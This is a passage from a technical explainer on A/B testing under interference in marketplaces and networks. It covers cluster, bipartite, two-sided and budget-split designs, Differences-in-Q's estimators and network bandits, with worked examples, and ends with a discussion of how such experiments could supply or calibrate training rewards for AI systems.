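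They tested it on a graph of Amazon product reviews, with about 1,000 groups of customers and 2.4 million groups of items. The graph was real, but they simulated the treatment and the customers' satisfaction scores. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the estimated effect.

| How items were assigned | Average effect of about 2 | Average effect of about 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.659 | 43.83 |
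| Clusters chosen almost entirely for exposure variance | 0.087 | 2.05 |
| Clusters of equal size | 0.072 | 1.86 |
| Exposure-Design, φ = 0.223 | 0.049 | 1.81 |

Clustering reduced the error by a factor of more than seven in every case. Exposure-Design's lead over the other clusterings is less certain, because the table uses the value of φ that turned out to work best. With φ = 1, Exposure-Design's errors were 0.057 and 2.24.

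The errors in the last column are much larger because of the noise described above. Satisfaction averaged about 2 in that simulation and about 0 at half exposure in the other. Even the best design had an error nearly as large as the average score, so a company would need to subtract a baseline before using the estimator on outcomes like these.

### Wrong weights and curved responses

Companies usually build the graph from past behaviour, which may be out of date. Suppose the buyer now gives half of their attention to a fourth seller that is missing from the graph, and divides the rest among the original three in the same proportions. With independent assignment, the estimator recovers only half of the treatment's effect on this buyer, because the other half comes through the missing seller.

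Mistakes about the size of the weights can matter less. If the company knows which sellers the buyer uses but not how much, it can give them equal weights. The estimate is then still right on average, whatever the true weights are, as long as a separate fair coin flip assigns each seller. Unequal weights can bias the estimate if they are wrong. For example, if the graph gives three sellers weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but the true weights are now 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected estimate is 76% of the buyer's true effect.

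The treatment can also change the graph. Doudchenko and colleagues give the example of Amazon Prime Day, when large discounts may lead buyers to look at products they would otherwise have ignored. Weights from an ordinary week would then not match the actual connections.

If buyers' responses to exposure are not linear, Harshaw and colleagues' estimator gives the average slope of the best-fitting straight line for each buyer's response, over the exposures the design produces. Suppose a buyer spends $10 more only if more than 90% of their sellers have the treatment. If the buyer has 100 sellers assigned independently, they almost never reach that level, and the expected estimate is close to zero. If the sellers are assigned in four equal clusters, the buyer has a 1 in 16 chance of full exposure, and the expected estimate is $5, half the true effect.

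Harshaw and colleagues simulated a curved response in which the outcome fell as exposure rose to 0.5, then returned to its starting point at 1. This was an easy case because the true effect and the slope of the best straight line were both zero.

Doudchenko and colleagues instead estimate the whole curve. Buyers with only a few sellers are more likely to have very high or low exposures, and they may also spend differently from other buyers. The method corrects for this by calculating each buyer's probability of getting a given exposure and using it to adjust or reweight the outcomes. It doesn't assume the curve is a straight line, but it still needs buyers with exposures near 0 and 1 to estimate the effect of a launch without extrapolating.

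### Buyers who affect each other through sellers

Sometimes a company treats and measures the same kind of unit, but those units affect each other through units of another kind. For example, a tool that makes some buyers willing to pay more for an item can raise its price for other buyers. Brennan, Mirrokni and Pouget-Abadie, in *Cluster Randomized Designs for One-Sided Bipartite Experiments* (2022), propose a way to cluster buyers for such experiments.

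A seller's dose is the treated share of its business. One way to measure a buyer's exposure is to average the doses of their sellers, weighted by how much the buyer uses each one. If a buyer makes 60% of their purchases from a seller with a dose of 0.5 and 40% from a seller with a dose of 0.25, their exposure is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

The same calculation gives how much one buyer's treatment changes another's exposure. Brennan and colleagues use these influences as edge weights in a graph that joins buyers directly. They divide the buyers into clusters of equal size so that the total weight between clusters is as small as possible. For a given number of clusters, this minimizes the worst-case bias of the naive estimate if outcomes are linear and the spillovers are bounded.

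Clustering the original graph of buyers and sellers can separate buyers who affect each other, because the graph has no direct links between buyers. Suppose two buyers use the same popular seller, but a limit on cluster size keeps both of them out of that seller's cluster. Their links to the seller are cut whether or not the two buyers share a cluster, so an algorithm that minimizes cut links may separate them. This increases the bias because the buyers still affect each other through the seller.

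Choosing clusters that spread out the sellers' doses can also fail. If a few wholesalers make most of the purchases, they largely determine the doses. The algorithm could then spread the doses well while ignoring most buyers.

Brennan and colleagues simulated 1,000 units on the treated side and 2,000 on the other, which can be thought of as buyers and sellers. The units formed 20 groups, and a buyer and seller in the same group had a 50% chance of being linked. The table shows the bias as a multiple of the true effect. The multiples are large because the true effect was small, since the direct effects and spillovers nearly cancelled.

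| Chance of a link between groups | Individual assignment | Clustering the original graph | Clustering by influence between buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5% | 12.6 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 12.8 | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 13.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

In the second row, only about 16% of links run between groups, but 31% of the bias remains even with the better method. Spillover passes through two links, from one buyer to a seller and from that seller to another buyer. The chance that both links stay inside the group is about 0.84² = 71%, so roughly 30% of the spillover leaves the group.

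They also tested a curved response, in which an outcome was informative only if a buyer's exposure was close enough to that of a full launch. When this required at least 75% of the weighted influences on a buyer to come from the buyer's own arm, their clusters removed almost all of the bias. At 85%, the clusters left 46% of the bias, and at 95% no method helped.

### Randomizing both sides

A company can also randomize buyers and sellers in the same test. It selects a random share of each and applies the treatment only when a selected buyer deals with a selected seller. Johari and colleagues call this two-sided randomization. Bajari, Burdick and colleagues independently proposed it as the simplest of a larger family of designs in *Multiple Randomization Designs* (2021).

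In the earlier example of better photos, not booking has a weight of 1, and all the listings together have a weight of 1 with old photos or 1.5 with new ones. If there are plenty of free listings, and the company selects half of the customers and half of the listings, customers make these bookings:

| | Bookings of unselected listings | Bookings of selected listings |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected customers | 25% | 25% |
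| Selected customers | 22.2% | 33.3% |

Only the bottom-right cell has new photos. Each group contains half of the listings, so doubling the figures in the bottom row gives 66.7% and 44.4%. The difference is 22.2 percentage points, which overestimates the true effect of 10 points by the same amount as listing randomization does.

The left-hand column helps explain the error. Both groups of customers see old photos on those listings, but selected customers book them less often because they prefer the listings with new photos. After doubling, the loss is 50% − 44.4% = 5.6 points. The same competition also gives selected listings extra bookings they would lose in a full launch. Subtracting the loss twice, to correct roughly for both errors, gives 11.1 points, close to the true value.

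When listings are scarce, the top row provides a similar correction for competition between customers. Johari and colleagues combine the two corrections, with weights that depend on the balance of supply and demand. They compared weaker and stronger versions of the correction in a simulated market with 5,000 listings. The stronger version had the lowest bias of the five estimators tested, but also the highest variance when supply and demand were roughly balanced.

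They also compared the stronger version with cluster randomization. Cluster randomization did better when customers had strong preferences for one type of listing, and two-sided randomization had less bias when customers were willing to book either type. The comparison favoured cluster randomization in one respect, because it assumed the company knew the true clusters.

Two-sided randomization requires a treatment that the company can turn on for one customer on one listing at a time, such as a photo or a badge. Like listing randomization, it therefore doesn't suit a new ranking algorithm or an AI shopping assistant that reads every listing and recommends one.

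### What the control pairs reveal

Bajari and colleagues represent an experiment as a grid with a row for each buyer and a column for each seller, where each cell gets either the treatment or the control. An ordinary buyer experiment gives every cell in a row the same version. Two-sided randomization selects buyers and sellers at random and treats a cell only if both its buyer and its seller were selected. This leaves three kinds of control cell: those where only the buyer was selected, those where only the seller was, and those where neither was. Random selection makes all three comparable before the test, so if their average outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, there must be spillovers. A buyer experiment has only one kind of control cell, so it cannot provide this check.

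Masoero, Vijaykumar and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Randomization Designs*, prove that the average for each kind of cell is unbiased under an assumption they call local interference. Under this assumption, a buyer-seller pair's outcome may depend only on whether that pair has the treatment, the share of sellers for which the buyer has it, and the share of buyers for which the seller has it. The assumption fails if treatment affects everyone at once, for example if treated pairs place so many orders that deliveries slow down across the market, even for pairs in which neither side was selected.

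Masoero and colleagues checked the theory with 200 simulated buyers and 150 sellers, selecting 45% of buyers and 55% of sellers. Their settings imply these average outcomes:

| Who was selected | Version | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Control | 3 |
| Buyer only | Control | 2.55 |
| Seller only | Control | 2.45 |
| Both | Treatment | 5 |

The spillovers are −0.45 for buyers and −0.55 for sellers. Treated pairs do 2 units better than pairs with neither side selected, and the direct effect without spillovers is 5 − 2.55 − 2.45 + 3 = 3. A launch would add only 1 unit. In the simulation's formula, each spillover is −1 times the selected share, so selecting everyone would lower the treated average from 5 to 4, compared with 3 when no one is selected.

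A test with a single pair of shares cannot show that spillovers grow in proportion to the treated share. Masoero and colleagues suggest dividing buyers and sellers into more than two groups, so that some receive the treatment with a few of their partners and others with nearly all of them. The company can then estimate how outcomes change with the treated share and extrapolate to 100% with more confidence.

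These designs can also improve precision when there are no spillovers. In that case, Masoero and colleagues recommend randomizing each buyer-seller pair while keeping the treated share equal for everyone. This generally gives more precise estimates than randomizing only buyers or only sellers.

### Splitting budgets

LinkedIn's budget-split tests, which gave each half of the members its own share of every campaign's budget, can also replace ordinary A/B tests. Liu and colleagues' system tracks spending and adjusts bids separately in each half.

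The design identifies the effect of a launch at the current budgets if nothing in one half affects the other and each half behaves like a smaller copy of the full market. It works for changes that members see and for changes to campaigns, such as a new bidding strategy. To test a campaign change, the company runs each campaign under both versions at the same time.

Liu and colleagues also compared how often different designs would detect an effect that a budget-split test would detect 80% of the time. In the two marketplaces they studied, a switchback would detect it 5.1% and 5.2% of the time, and a test that randomized campaigns would detect it 5.2% and 12% of the time. The switchbacks were almost useless, since they barely exceeded the usual 5% rate of false positives. Some changes aim to improve a campaign's results over a week, and testing them with a switchback requires blocks at least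 that long. LinkedIn's budget-split tests detected harmful changes worth millions of dollars a year that campaign-level tests had missed.

The design needs budgets that the company can divide finely. An advertiser with $100 to spend on $20 ads could buy five ads in the full market, but only two in each half. An employer with one job to fill cannot split it. The budgets also have to stay in proportion. If a better algorithm persuades advertisers to spend more, and the company splits the extra money equally between the treatment and control halves, the test misses that benefit. Models that predict clicks could still learn from both halves unless the company also divides their training logs.

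## Estimators and learning methods that account for interference

A company can also run an ordinary A/B test and correct the result for interference afterwards. Every such correction relies on some knowledge of how the interference works. For example, the company may know that customers affect each other only through the remaining stock, or that people affect only their contacts.

### Counting the later effects of each action

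Farias and colleagues propose the Differences-in-Q's estimator for markets like the cabin example. It subtracts the later bookings that each booking prevents, then compares the arms.

It treats the experiment as a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step, the system is in some state (the cabin is free or occupied) and the company takes an action (it gives the arriving customer the treatment or the control). The company then receives a reward (1 for a booking), and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

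The long-run value of taking action a in state s is called its Q-value:

Q(s, a) = expected sum of (reward − g) over this step and all later ones

Here g is the experiment's average reward per step, and subtracting it keeps the sum finite. After the first action, coin flips continue to assign the actions as usual. The sum includes later customers' bookings, so it captures one customer's effect on others. The naive estimate compares the arms' average immediate rewards, while Differences-in-Q's compares their average Q-values.

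With the same numbers as before, the calculation for the cabin is short.

1. During the test, the company makes g = 0.1715 bookings per period.
2. A booking occupies the cabin for three periods on average. At the average rate, the company would have made 3 × 0.1715 = 0.515 bookings in that time, so each booking adds only 1 − 0.515 = 0.485 bookings in the long run.
3. The naive estimate, 0.0194, counts each extra booking in full. Counting it as 0.485 of a booking gives 0.0194 × 0.485 = 0.0094, which matches the true effect to four decimal places.

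Farias and colleagues' approximate formula puts the remaining error at 3% of the true effect here, but solving the model exactly gives an error of only about 0.1%.

A small error remains because the Q-values assume that later customers will keep getting a mixture of versions, whereas after a launch they would all get the same one. A real company would also have to estimate the Q-values from its records, by finding a value for each state that equals, on average, the next reward minus g plus the value of the next state.

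### Bias against noise

Farias and colleagues prove that, in general, if the treatment changes the probabilities of the next state by at most δ, the bias of Differences-in-Q's is at most proportional to δ². The true effect and the naive estimate's bias are usually both proportional to δ. Halving the treatment's strength would therefore leave the naive estimate's percentage error about the same, but roughly halve the bound on the percentage error of Differences-in-Q's. The bound is looser for systems that take a long time to settle.

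Off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would perform from data gathered under another, can remove the bias completely. Here it uses data from a mixed test to predict the results of a full launch. A simple version gives extra weight to stretches of data in which, by chance, every customer was treated. If a fair coin assigns each customer, a run of ten treated customers has a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, so it gets a weight of 1,024. Other versions reweight the states of the system, much as weighted training reweights a shared log, but their estimates are still very noisy in large markets.

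For a rental market with N identical listings, the three approaches compare as follows.

| Estimator | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proportional to δ | Roughly constant |
| Differences-in-Q's | At most proportional to δ² | At most proportional to N |
| Unbiased off-policy evaluation | None | Grows exponentially with N |

In a simulated market with 5,000 listings, Differences-in-Q's had a lower overall error than the naive estimate, two-sided randomization and several off-policy methods, however long the test ran. Two-sided randomization could do better when demand far exceeded supply.

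A harder test used a simulator of ride-hailing in Manhattan, with about 300,000 requests and 7,000 drivers a day. The treatment made the app more willing to send an idle driver instead of one who already had passengers. Three versions of this rule had true effects of +0.5%, −0.9% and −4.6%. Only Differences-in-Q's got the sign right for all three. Its bias was larger relative to the effect than in the rental market, partly because there are too many possible arrangements of drivers to estimate a separate value for each. Farias and colleagues summarized each arrangement by how many drivers had no passengers, one passenger and so on, and their theory doesn't cover the error this adds.

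Trust-region methods in reinforcement learning, which limit how far each update can move the policy, already use a similar approximation. They score a new policy's actions by their Q-values under the old policy. Farias and colleagues prove that a variant based on their estimator has a smaller bias when actions only slightly change what happens next. However, Q-values correct for interference only if they include other people's later rewards, such as the contacts' replies in the messaging example.

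### Videos that compete for viewers' time

*Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Douyin wanted to know whether letting creators stream in high definition would increase the total time viewers spend on the app. It had to randomize creators, because the feature changes what a creator broadcasts to everyone. But creators compete for viewers' time, so if a viewer watches one stream for longer, that time may come from other creators' streams.

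The Douyin estimator assigns each video all the watching time from that video to the end of the session. If half of the videos have the treatment, it adds these amounts for treated videos, subtracts them for control videos, and multiplies the result by 2. It doesn't require a record of the viewer's state, which could include mood, battery level and everything watched so far.

Suppose a viewer always leaves after 10 minutes and, if there is time, watches each high-definition video for 6 minutes and each ordinary one for 5. Each session then has two videos, and the true effect of high definition on total time is zero. The four combinations of high-definition and ordinary videos are equally likely.

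| Videos shown | Minutes watched | Naive estimate | Differences-in-Q's |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 6, 4 | 2 × (6 + 4) = 20 | 2 × (10 + 4) = 28 |
| High, ordinary | 6, 4 | 2 × (6 − 4) = 4 | 2 × (10 − 4) = 12 |
| Ordinary, high | 5, 5 | 2 × (−5 + 5) = 0 | 2 × (−10 + 5) = −10 |
| Ordinary, ordinary | 5, 5 | 2 × (−5 − 5) = −20 | 2 × (−10 − 5) = −30 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 |

The naive estimate finds a gain of one minute per session that doesn't exist.

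Farias and colleagues built the estimator into Douyin's experimentation platform and tried it in real experiments, but the figures they report come from a simulation calibrated to Douyin's user data. In the simulation, the treatment makes people watch each video for longer, and they become more likely to leave as their total watching time rises. The table shows the results for 100 million viewers, about a day's traffic, as percentages of total watching time without the treatment.

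| True effect | Naive estimate | Differences-in-Q's, adjusted | Standard deviation, adjusted Differences-in-Q's | Standard deviation, off-policy evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | +0.30 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 35.4 |
| −0.17 | +0.99 | −0.15 | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| −0.50 | +2.95 | −0.49 | 0.03 | 32.0 |
| −1.89 | +9.43 | −1.92 | 0.04 | 26.2 |

The naive estimate had the wrong sign every time. For the three larger effects, it was also five to six times as large as the true effect. Off-policy evaluation was right on average, but its estimates varied too much for a single test to be useful.

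Without the adjustment in the table, the standard deviation of Differences-in-Q's was between 2 and 3, larger than any of the true effects. The adjusted version uses data from a separate group of viewers to predict how much longer a viewer will stay, then works with the difference between the actual and predicted times. This also protects against small faults in the randomization. When the simulated platform treated 50.1% of videos instead of 50%, the unadjusted version estimated gains of 2.7% to 5%, while the adjusted version's estimates barely changed.

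The simulation shows that the correction works when a viewer's limited time causes the interference. It can't show how often real tests at Douyin have the wrong sign, because its rule for when viewers leave makes the treatment harmful. The method assumes that the treatment doesn't change which videos the app recommends, and it counts only what happens before the session ends. If high-definition streams drained people's batteries and they opened the app less often the next day, the estimate would miss that loss.

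### Small pay changes and a model of the market

Wager and Xu use a model of the whole market to estimate the gradient that a learning system needs. Their main example is a platform that decides how much to pay its suppliers, such as drivers. Each driver decides whether to work that day based on expected earnings, the pay per ride times the expected number of rides. When more drivers work, each gets fewer rides.

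The platform runs what Wager and Xu call a local experiment:

1. It flips a coin for each driver and raises or lowers that driver's pay by the same tiny amount.
2. It compares how many drivers work in the two groups, which gives a driver's response to a change in their own pay.
3. It uses a model of how rides per driver depend on supply and demand to work out the response if everyone's pay changed.
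4. It calculates the slope of its objective, such as profit, and adjusts everyone's pay in the direction that raises it.

Because the raises and cuts balance, the total number of drivers hardly changes, and both groups face the same market.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 drivers, half of whom work on a given day. Each working driver gives 10 rides, and for each ride the customer pays $30 and the driver gets $20. The platform raises pay by 10 cents for some drivers and cuts it by 10 cents for others, and finds that 51% of drivers with the raise work, compared with 49% of those with the cut. An individual driver's chance of working therefore rises by 10 percentage points per dollar, which means that 1% more pay makes a driver 4% more likely to work.

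If everyone's pay rises, competition weakens this response. Suppose 1% more drivers means 0.25% fewer rides for each. If a 1% raise for everyone brings in y% more drivers, expected earnings rise by only about 1 − 0.25y percent. The number of drivers must then satisfy y = 4 × (1 − 0.25y), which gives y = 2. The market response is half of what the local experiment measured. Wager and Xu's general formula is

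market response = individual response / (1 + R)

where R is the percentage increase in a driver's chance of working from 1% more pay, times the percentage fall in rides per driver from 1% more drivers. Here R = 4 × 0.25 = 1.

To a first approximation, raising everyone's pay by a dollar, or 5%, would bring in 10% more drivers and 7.5% more rides. That is 3,750 extra rides a day at a margin of $10, or $37,500. But the platform would also pay an extra dollar on each of its existing 50,000 rides. The slope of profit is −$12,500 a day per dollar, so the platform should cut pay. If it ignored competition between drivers, it would expect 20% more rides, calculate a slope of +$50,000 and raise pay.

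The result depends on the market model being right. If the platform believed that 1% more drivers meant 0.15% fewer rides per driver, instead of 0.25%, it would calculate a slope of about +$3,100 and move pay in the wrong direction. Adding drivers to the experiment would measure the individual response more precisely but wouldn't correct this error. The platform also couldn't detect the error from the pay changes, because they leave the total number of drivers almost unchanged. To check the model, it would need another source of variation, such as changing everyone's pay on certain days. The equal-split price correction avoids this problem by measuring the effect across groups directly.

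The formula also assumes that drivers treat 1% fewer rides like 1% less pay. If they especially dislike waiting, a fall in rides would discourage them more than the formula predicts. Wager and Xu suggest versions for drivers who dislike risk and for surge pricing. They know of no such formula for vaccines, because how much a person benefits when fewer neighbours are infected can't be calculated from how well the vaccine protects the person who gets it.

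Wager and Xu compare their method with changing everyone's pay from day to day, which makes it hard to separate the effect of pay from that of the weather. If the market model is correct, the total regret of their method over T days grows at most in proportion to log T in large markets where profit has a single well-defined peak. Without a market model, no method that pays everyone the same amount on any given day can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T.

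They also simulated 200 days of learning, repeated 1,000 times. The average daily loss during learning, relative to the best fixed pay, was 0.025 for local experiments and at least 0.57 for the alternatives that changed everyone's pay. These simulations gave the platform the correct market model, so they don't measure the effect of a wrong one.

### Choosing whom to treat on a network

Sometimes the best policy is to treat only some people. Suppose a company can give one more employee an AI assistant. One candidate would save two hours a week and affect nobody else. Another would save one hour and also save four colleagues half an hour each. The second candidate is the better choice, by 3 hours to 2, but an algorithm that scored people only on their own outcomes would choose the first.

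Researchers treat this as a bandit problem in which each choice is a complete list of who gets which version, and they measure regret against the best list. With two versions and 100 people, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) lists, too many for an algorithm to try them all.

*Graph-Dependent Regret Bounds in Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference* (Jamshidi, Shahverdikondori and Kiyavash, 2025) simplifies the problem by assuming that people are affected only by their direct contacts and that the company knows who those contacts are. If there are two options and everyone has three contacts, each person has only 2⁴ = 16 possible situations. The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the reward in each situation, as UCB does for single options, and picks the list of assignments with the highest total. It collects its first data quickly by running through the situations of many people at once, choosing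 people who are not connected and have no contacts in common.

For two versions, N people and at most Δ contacts each, the average regret per person after T rounds is at most proportional to

√(T × 2^(Δ+1) × log(TN))

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret over T rounds can never exceed T, and the guarantee is informative only when it is below T. If we ignore the constant factor, the guarantee for a network of 1,000 people falls below T after about 200 rounds if everyone has three contacts, but only after about 36,000 if everyone has ten.

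Even with perfect estimates, the best list can be very hard to compute, so the guarantee assumes that the company has a way to find it. Jamshidi and colleagues tested the algorithm only in simulations.

Stronger assumptions make larger networks manageable. *Scalable Policy Maximization Under Network Interference* (Gleich, Laber and Volfovsky, 2026) assumes that the effect of a person's own treatment adds to the effect of their contacts' treatments, and that the contacts' effect depends only on how many of them are treated. If these effects are also the same for everyone, a network with up to ten contacts per person has 11 unknown numbers: one for a person's own treatment, and one for each possible number of treated contacts from one to ten.

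The algorithm uses Thompson sampling. In each round, it draws a plausible set of values for the unknown numbers and chooses the best list for those values. With D unknown numbers and n people, total regret over T rounds is at most proportional to D√(nT) × log(nT), and no algorithm can guarantee much better. The bound on regret per person falls as the network grows, because everyone's outcomes help estimate the same few numbers.

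The network may change between rounds, but the company must observe it each time. Gleich and colleagues ran the algorithm on simulated networks of up to 1,000 people. In a network of eight, it still worked well when up to 20% of the connections it was given were wrong.

### Learning an unknown network

Companies often don't know who affects whom. *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes an algorithm that learns the network while it chooses whom to treat. It starts with a random guess at the network and repeats two steps:

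1. Treating the current guess as correct, it estimates the effects of treatment.
2. Treating those effects as correct, it goes through every pair of people and asks whether their past outcomes fit better with a connection between them or without one. It then adds or removes the connection at random, with probabilities that reflect the fit.

After ten repetitions, it chooses the best list for its current guess, observes everyone's outcomes and starts again.

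If spillovers simply add up, each person has a single score, like the 3 hours and 2 hours in the assistant example. A company that can treat B people should treat those with the B highest scores. If R is the most that a single round can lose, the expected regret is at most

R × √(½ × nTB × log(en/B))

where e is about 2.718. The proof covers an ideal version of the algorithm that samples exactly from its beliefs, while the real one samples approximately.

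Gleich and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated outcomes on two real networks, one of borrowing between 63 households in a village and the other of friendships between 121 students. Over 10,000 rounds, its regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds on both networks, while the regret of an algorithm that ignored interference grew at a steady rate. Because the algorithm didn't know the network, its regret was still about four times that of one that did. The number of rounds is also a practical obstacle, since at one round a day the experiment would last 27 years.

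A simpler model learns faster if it is roughly right, but can fail badly if it isn't. In another simulation with eight people, the effect of treating two of someone's contacts together differed from the sum of the effects of treating each alone. The table shows the median regret after 2,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | Weak interactions | Strong interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Model that includes interactions | 141 | 134 |
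| Model that assumes effects add up | 101 | 4,358 |
| Earlier general method (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) | 1,571 | 2,435 |

In *Learning to target with network interference*, Wang, Bastani and colleagues (2026) analyze how much it helps to know the network. They assume that effects are additive and that each person's outcome depends on the treatment of at most s people, though one person may affect thousands of others.

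The table shows how regret grows in a population of d people, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the regret per person when d = 1,000, s = 10 and T = 10,000, and each person's treatment affects ten people. These numbers are useful only for comparing the rows. The first three rows show the limits on regret that Wang and colleagues' algorithms guarantee, and the last shows the worst-case regret that no algorithm of this kind can avoid.

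| What the company knows | Total regret | Example, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Who affects whom | d√(sT) | 316 |
| How many people each person affects | ds√T | 1,000 |
| Only the limit s, with each person's outcome recorded | d(sT)^(2/3) | 2,154 |
| Only the sum of everyone's outcomes | d√(dT) | 3,162 |

A company that looks only at the total does worst because it has to detect whether treating one person helped a few friends amid the random variation in a thousand people's outcomes. With individual records, it can look for the change in just the few people affected.

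In simulations and a partly simulated test on a real social network, Wang and colleagues' algorithms outperformed methods that ignored the network. Their model assumes no carryover between rounds, so, as in a switchback experiment, rounds must be long if people's habits change slowly.

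## Choosing a design for an AI system's training signal

A design that leads to good launch decisions may be too slow or too coarse for training a model, which requires a score for each update, and ideally for each response. To decide on a launch, a company needs only one answer and can wait a few weeks for it.

### The designs as sources of reward

The table compares the designs on the properties that matter for training. An independent assignment is one coin flip that assigns a user, a cluster or a block of time. The numbers of clusters and regions are examples.

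| Design | Spillover it blocks | Independent assignments a week | Delay | What it can score | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | None | One per user | Hours to days | Single responses | Users don't affect each other |
| Separate training logs | Learning from the other arm's data | One per user, but only one trained model per arm | Days to weeks | Whole policies | Each arm produces enough data |
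| Clusters | Between members of a cluster | 1,000 with 1,000 clusters | Days to weeks | Whole policies | Few links run between clusters |
| Switchback in one market, daily blocks | Between people using the service at the same time | 7 | Weeks | Whole policies | Carryover ends early in each block |
| Switchback in 100 regions, daily blocks | Between people in the same region | 700 | A week or more | Whole policies | Carryover ends early, and regions don't affect each other |
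| Bipartite | Sales that move between sellers | One per seller or cluster of sellers | Days to weeks | Whole policies | The graph is correct |
| Two-sided | None, but it reveals spillover on both sides | One per buyer and one per seller | Days to weeks | Whole policies | Spillover depends only on treated shares |
| Budget split | Competition for advertisers' budgets | One per user | A day to a week or more | Whole policies | Half the market behaves like all of it |
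| Differences-in-Q's | None, but it corrects for later effects | One per action | Until later effects appear | Single actions | The records include everyone affected |
| Small pay or price changes | None, but a market model corrects for competition | One per supplier | Days | A few adjustable settings | The market model is right |

Users and clusters usually stay in one arm for the whole test, so a second week adds outcomes but no new random assignments, whereas a switchback adds new random assignments every week.

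Cluster tests and switchbacks can compare models, but they provide little information about individual responses. Suppose the members of a cluster receive 1,000 responses a day, and each response adds a random amount to the cluster's total. If training scores every response by the whole total, each score includes the noise from the other 999 responses. Its variance is about 1,000 times that of a score for the response alone, so training would need about 1,000 times as much data.

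### Updates outpace experiments

A five-hour training cycle like Cursor's allows about 34 updates a week. A switchback with daily blocks in a single market provides seven assignments in that time, so the model would change about five times within each block.

Switching 100 regions separately raises the number of assignments to 700 a week, or about 21 per update, but the results may still be imprecise. Pankratev (2026), in *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, derives a formula for the variance of such tests at companies like DoorDash, a delivery service:

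variance ≈ 4σ²/N + 4σₛ²(1 + v²)/K

N is the number of orders, and σ² is the total variance of an order's outcome. σₛ² is the part of that variance that comes from shocks affecting a whole region or period, such as a storm. K is the number of region-period combinations, and v measures how unequal they are in size (the standard deviation of their order counts divided by the mean). Adding orders shrinks the first term but not the second.

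In Pankratev's example of a typical market, each region has an average of 20 orders per hour, v is 1.5, and shocks account for 20% of the variance. Without the factors common to both designs, a test that assigns orders individually has a variance of 1/20 = 0.05. The switchback adds 0.2 × (1 + 1.5²) = 0.65, for a total of 0.70, so it needs 14 times as much data for the same precision. The formula leaves out carryover, which would increase the switchback's disadvantage.

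Suppose shocks have a standard deviation of 10% of the average outcome, and v is again 1.5. With 700 assignments and plenty of orders, the standard error is 2 × 10% × √(3.25/700) = 1.4%, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.7%. If a week's 34 updates together improve the outcome by 2%, each adds about 0.06%. The margin of error is 45 times as large.

Even the whole week's gain would be hard to detect, so the company would do better to compare the current model with the one from four weeks earlier. At the same rate of improvement, the two would differ by about 8%.

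The gap in pace may narrow as AI agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and get feedback every few hours or less often.

### Choosing among finished policies

The most widely tested approach is to train on a reward that is quick and easy to measure, then use a slower experiment to choose among the finished policies. Lyft, Facebook and LinkedIn have used interference-resistant designs to evaluate finished systems. Meta also compared finished versions of its chatbot, but assigned users to them individually.

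Choosing the best of many candidates creates another problem, because the winner may simply have been lucky. Kim and colleagues propose a rule for a ride-hailing company that has to decide which zones should get driver bonuses:

1. The company randomly splits its experimental records in half and uses one half to propose sets of zones.
2. With the other half, it estimates how each set would affect a protected group, such as the zones where riders wait longest.
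3. It subtracts an allowance for bias and another for sampling noise, large enough to cover all the candidates at once.
4. Among the sets that stay within an agreed limit on losses, it picks the one with the largest estimated gain. If none qualifies, it changes nothing.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on a simulator built from 3.1 million New York City ride-hailing trips. In the scenario where only underserved zones lost drivers to neighbouring zones, the rule exceeded the limit in 2 of 3,571 selections, compared with 16% of selections for a rule that used only the estimates. The safer rule made no selection about a quarter of the time.

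A training loop could similarly keep its old checkpoint unless the new one passed, but the company would first have to deploy the new checkpoint to some clusters or regions. Kim and colleagues' method predicts the results of new combinations of a treatment that the company has already tested, and a new checkpoint is a new treatment.

### Calibrating a cheap reward

A company could also use an occasional interference-resistant experiment to correct a reward it calculates for every response. Suppose the company with the email assistant can measure the time a draft saves its sender, but not the time readers spend on it. Each user sends 50 emails a week, and the padding assistant adds 100 words to each.

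1. The assistant saves its user two hours a week, or 2.4 minutes per email.
2. A cluster experiment, corrected for leakage, shows that everyone loses an hour a week overall. Readers must therefore lose three hours, or 3.6 minutes per email.
3. The company subtracts 3.6 minutes from a draft's score for every 100 extra words.
4. A padded draft now scores 2.4 − 3.6 = −1.2 minutes. A draft that saves the same time with only 20 extra words scores 2.4 − 0.72 = 1.68 minutes.

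Training can then use the corrected score for every draft, but one comparison can set only one penalty. If an unclear tone also slows readers down, the company needs another arm that varies the tone. Training may also lead the model to write drafts with problems the penalty doesn't cover, such as short but confusing ones.

This proposal rests on reasoning, and no company appears to have published a test of it. Companies have calibrated short-term measures for other purposes. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a 2023 evaluation of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, which used 14 days of data to predict outcomes at 63 days. The predictions were 95% consistent with the later outcomes, and 79% of the launch recommendations based on them were justified.

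Persson (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, used language models in place of people to predict the results of headline tests at the news site Upworthy. The models' raw answers recovered 39% of the effect on people, and calibrating them to human data removed the shortfall. Neither example dealt with interference, so they support the general method but not its use against spillovers.

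*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) explains when a prediction model trained on past data remains valid in a new experiment. The users and their short-term signals need to be similar, the relationship between signals and outcomes has to be stable, and the treatments should affect the signals in similar ways. But training deliberately changes the treatment. An AI model updated every five hours would change about 134 times during a four-week experiment, so the correction would describe a version that users no longer had. The company would have to check whether the corrected reward predicted the result of each new experiment.

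### Estimating gradients directly

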